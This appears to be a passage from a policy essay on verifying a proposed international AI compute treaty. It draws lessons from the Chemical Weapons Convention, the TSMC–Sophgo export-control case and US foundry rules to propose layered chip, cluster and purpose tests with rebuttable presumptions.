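| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Organic chemicals on no schedule | Many commercial products | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

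A government must declare a plant that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene a year, but inspectors have no routine right to visit it. A compute treaty could likewise require states to declare more facilities than inspectors may routinely visit.

### What each part did about Novichok

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s. None of them was on the schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

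The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban applied from the start to the nerve agent used in Salisbury, because whoever made it meant to poison people with it. The agent was not listed in the convention's schedules, but this gave nobody a legal defence. In April 2018 the convention's inspectorate confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

The lists had not helped anyone find the agent before the attack, since inspectors had no routine reason to look for it. Six months before the attack, the inspectorate had confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, nearly 40,000 tonnes. States must declare every chemical weapon they hold, whether or not it is on a schedule, so Russia would have had to declare any Novichok weapons. But this duty did not help inspectors discover undeclared weapons. The convention's remaining tool was a challenge inspection, which no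 party requested in its first 25 years.

The additions to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules in the convention's history, took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was similar to the new entries but not among them. The poisoning was still illegal under the general purpose criterion.

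A compute treaty would need a faster way to deal with unlisted hardware than amending a list, because a large cluster could finish a banned training run long before the parties had amended the list.

### Presumptions and the Sophgo case

A *rebuttable presumption* is a rule that treats proof of one fact as proof of another until someone disproves the second. For example, courts in many countries presume that a person missing for seven years is dead. Drafters can use a presumption when the fact that matters is hard to prove but correlates with something inspectors can measure.

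US regulators turned to this approach after an export-control failure at TSMC. American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Analysts later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies.

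Under a test based on knowledge, regulators would have to show that TSMC was aware of a high probability that the chips were for Huawei or exceeded the control limits, while TSMC could point to what its customer had told it. The warning signs in force at the time were weak. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs, to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the control limits. BIS added that contracts could stop a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that a customer could have one company make dies and another package them into a product that exceeded the limits.

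The foundry rule of January 2025 replaced reliance on customers' statements with two facts that are easier to check, the manufacturing process and the transistor count. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the company that packages the chip. Any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, counts as an upper-tier chip unless a trusted designer supplies performance figures, or the foundry or an approved packager certifies that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia and Boeing, and 24 packagers. It expected only 375 more licence applications a year. In the same month, it put Sophgo on the Entity List.

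The standard estimate of the transistor count, based on die area and process density, may be well above the true count, as the Bureau of Industry and Security notes, so a chip that passes on the estimate certainly passes in fact. For borderline chips, foundries can count from the design file instead. TSMC's 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, and its 7-nanometre process about 91 million. The largest single die that the estimate would clear is therefore:

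30 billion ÷ 29 million ≈ 1,030 square millimetres at 16 nanometres

30 billion ÷ 91 million ≈ 330 square millimetres at 7 nanometres

Standard chip-printing machines cannot make a die larger than about 858 square millimetres, so every product with a single 16-nanometre die would pass. At 7 nanometres, a phone processor would pass easily, but an 814-square-millimetre die, the size of the H100's, would fail.

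### The tightening of November 2026

BIS narrowed these routes in November 2026. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that the transistor-count routes no longer apply to designers in countries of concern such as China and Russia, or in the five countries that BIS added to its licence requirements. Designers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in any of these countries are also excluded. The change is meant to stop Chinese-owned firms abroad from splitting an AI chip into dies below the limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. These designers can now overcome the presumption only as approved or authorised designers, and companies with Chinese parents cannot obtain either status.

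The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC immediately ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence. Before the change, TSMC could check certain Chinese designs itself to determine whether the controls applied, and some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to its 7-nanometre process. Those designers are now generally limited to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

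The wider presumption also covers harmless products. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists chips for phones, televisions and cars among those at risk. A television chip with a single 16-nanometre die cannot contain 30 billion transistors, but a Chinese designer can no longer use that fact to rebut the presumption. The outcome now depends on who designed the chip as well as on what the foundry measured. BIS could accept this because it was controlling a rival's access to foreign factories. China would hardly sign a treaty whose presumptions only American designers could rebut, so a treaty would have to let every party rebut them with the same evidence.

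### A layered clause

Drafters can join the three tests in one clause by using a presumption of this kind. The MIRI draft has most of the parts but no presumption for borderline chips.

The *specification layer* would decide which chips states count. Drafters could list every processor with a TPP of 1,600 or more, the lowest figure in the US entry. That would cover the H20 and many gaming cards, but the cards' owners would have no obligations, because the manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and its government would report production and sales. A low threshold is therefore more tolerable here than in a treaty under which every listed chip leads to an inspection. If a processor made on an advanced process had 30 billion transistors or more, the inspectorate would presume that it had a TPP of 4,800, and so was on the list, until a laboratory that both sides accepted had measured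 it.

Under the *cluster layer*, owners would have to declare sites above MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and admit inspectors. Only listed chips would count toward the threshold.

The *purpose layer* would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations on any hardware, including unlisted chips and chips at small sites. Inspectors would have no routine duties under this layer, but a party with credible information about a banned run could request a challenge inspection.

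The burden of proof would differ between the layers.

| Layer | What the inspectorate or an accuser must show | What the state concerned must show |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The chip's manufacturing process and estimated transistor count | That its measured TPP is lower than presumed |
| Cluster | That listed chips above the threshold are together or linked | What the chips at a declared site are running |
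| Purpose | Credible information about a banned run, then evidence of the run itself | Nothing at first, except that it must admit inspectors and produce the records it had to keep |

Under Article VII of the If Anyone Builds It draft, hardware at declared sites must be switched off if the inspectorate concludes that its methods cannot give enough assurance that the hardware is not being used for prohibited activity. This rule is severe because it is hard for inspectors to establish what chips are doing. A milder treaty could limit the number of chips in use or the links between them until inspectors had better methods.

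Under Article II of the same draft, AI development that exceeds the training limits without the inspectorate's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser therefore has to prove only the size of the run and the lack of permission. The article gives states no way to rebut the assumption.

### The weather institute

Suppose a government weather institute has 400 undeclared accelerators. A domestic foundry made the chips on a 7-nanometre process, and each has a 600-square-millimetre die. Their data sheet lists a TPP of 1,500. A former engineer at the institute tells a foreign government that the institute is training a large language model.

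The estimated transistor count is above 30 billion, assuming the same density as TSMC's process:

600 × 91 million ≈ 55 billion

The inspectorate would presume that the chips were on the list, at a TPP of 4,800 each. Together they would have 1.92 million TPP, or about 121 H100-equivalents, so the institute would have to declare the site and admit inspectors. The inspectorate could require this without proving anything about the language model. The government could dispute the presumption by sending sample chips for testing.

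If the laboratory measured a TPP of 2,600, the false data sheet would have concealed a cluster of about 66 H100-equivalents. The government would have broken the treaty by not declaring the cluster, whatever the chips were used for. Inspectors would go in, and the government would have to explain what work the chips were doing.

If the laboratory confirmed 1,500, which is plausible for a chip built mainly for the 64-bit arithmetic of weather models, the chips would leave the list and the site would no longer be covered. The 400 chips would still have the computing power of about 38 H100s, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about ten months. Only the purpose layer would then apply, and the burden would shift to the accusing government, which would have to persuade the treaty's council that the engineer was credible. If it did, inspectors could look for saved copies of a model and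 for job records. Records of weather simulations would close the case, but missing records would be a breach if the treaty required the institute to keep them.

Drafters could avoid the last case by counting unlisted chips towards the cluster threshold. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters of chips that no factory had registered, and many more scientific computers would become subject to inspection.

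### Purpose as a pretext for intrusion

A government that wants to see inside a rival's laboratory could accuse the rival of secret training to gain access. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The temptation to spy would be greater under a compute treaty, because data centres hold commercial secrets and often military ones.

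The MIRI text includes several safeguards on challenge inspections. A majority of the 15-member council must approve each inspection, a party can receive at most 20 a year on its territory, and both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. The accused state then has 24 hours to grant access. These safeguards could also protect a guilty state. It could object to one inspector after another, or a friendly government could use up the 20 inspections on innocent sites, although the council would have to approve those inspections.

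The voting rule matters more. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The MIRI text requires eight votes from its 15-member council to approve an inspection, whereas the convention's rule would require 12 votes to block one. The convention's easier rule did not lead to harassing requests. No party requested a challenge inspection in 25 years, which suggests that states may use them too rarely. This record is only modest reassurance for a compute treaty, however, because few governments expect to learn valuable secrets from a rival's chemical plant.

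The If Anyone Builds It draft could also give states a pretext for force, which is more dangerous. Article XII allows parties, as a last resort, to destroy AI hardware by military means when they have credible evidence that someone is developing or about to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Combined with the assumption about purpose in Article II, evidence of a large unauthorised training run could be enough to meet that standard. The draft requires any action to be necessary and proportionate and lets a state complain to the council about misuse. Drafters would do better to apply the assumption only to inspections and require direct evidence of the danger before anyone uses force, because a mistaken air strike would do much more harm than an unnecessary inspection.

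### Disputes at every layer

A government can dispute each of the three tests in turn, first the chip's TPP, then whether its sites are linked, then what the work was for. Each dispute could take months, while a large site could finish a banned run in days.

In the United States, even a presumption based on plain numbers quickly led to arguments. Two months after the foundry rule appeared, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025) sent BIS comments and questions about particular provisions. BIS had by then corrected the rule's licensing table, but the corrected text contains an error. One paragraph requires foundries to presume that chips *below* 30 billion transistors are controlled, although the January explanation uses "exceeding" and the rest of the rule makes sense only with that reading. A government looking for a way out of a treaty would make more of such an error than a foundry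 did.

Drafters can limit the damage by stating what applies during a dispute. In the weather institute's case, the chips would count at 4,800 each until the laboratory reported, so the government would gain nothing from delay. The MIRI text requires a state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but it sets no deadline for the council to decide whether there was a violation. A treaty would need one, and a rule for what happens if the council misses it.

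Combining the tests also makes some disputes unnecessary. If a site has 5,000 registered H100s, inspectors are entitled to be there whatever the government says the chips are for. Parties would mostly argue about purpose at undeclared sites and where inspectors had found signs of training, whereas under a treaty that relied on purpose alone, they might have to argue about it at every site.

### If states accept only the countable part

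Governments may agree to register chips and declare clusters but refuse challenge inspections. Some arms control treaties have only one of the two halves.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a purpose-based ban much like the one on chemical weapons, but it has no lists of items that states must routinely declare and no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. A state can therefore easily join and then violate a treaty that has a purpose clause but nothing to count.

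Agreements that only count things have the opposite weakness. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, also signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count from satellites. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, and the number of warheads rose steeply while the agreement was in force. A compute treaty with only the specification and cluster layers would have a similar gap, because the operator of a declared site could lawfully train any model with inspectors watching.

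Under such a treaty, every party would still know roughly how much computing power the others had and where, and the parties could add limits on training later without starting a new inventory. Drafters could also write the purpose ban into the first treaty and leave challenge inspections to a later protocol. A party that discovered a banned run through its own intelligence could then at least accuse the other of a breach. Judging by the 2001 talks, though, the protocol might never follow.

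The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can accept a treaty that combines both tests and allows challenge inspections. But by the 1990s most governments saw little military value in chemical weapons, and the chemical industry had helped negotiate the convention. Governments and companies value advanced AI far more, so a compute treaty would probably have to offer something in return, such as easier access to chips for states that accept the end-use test.
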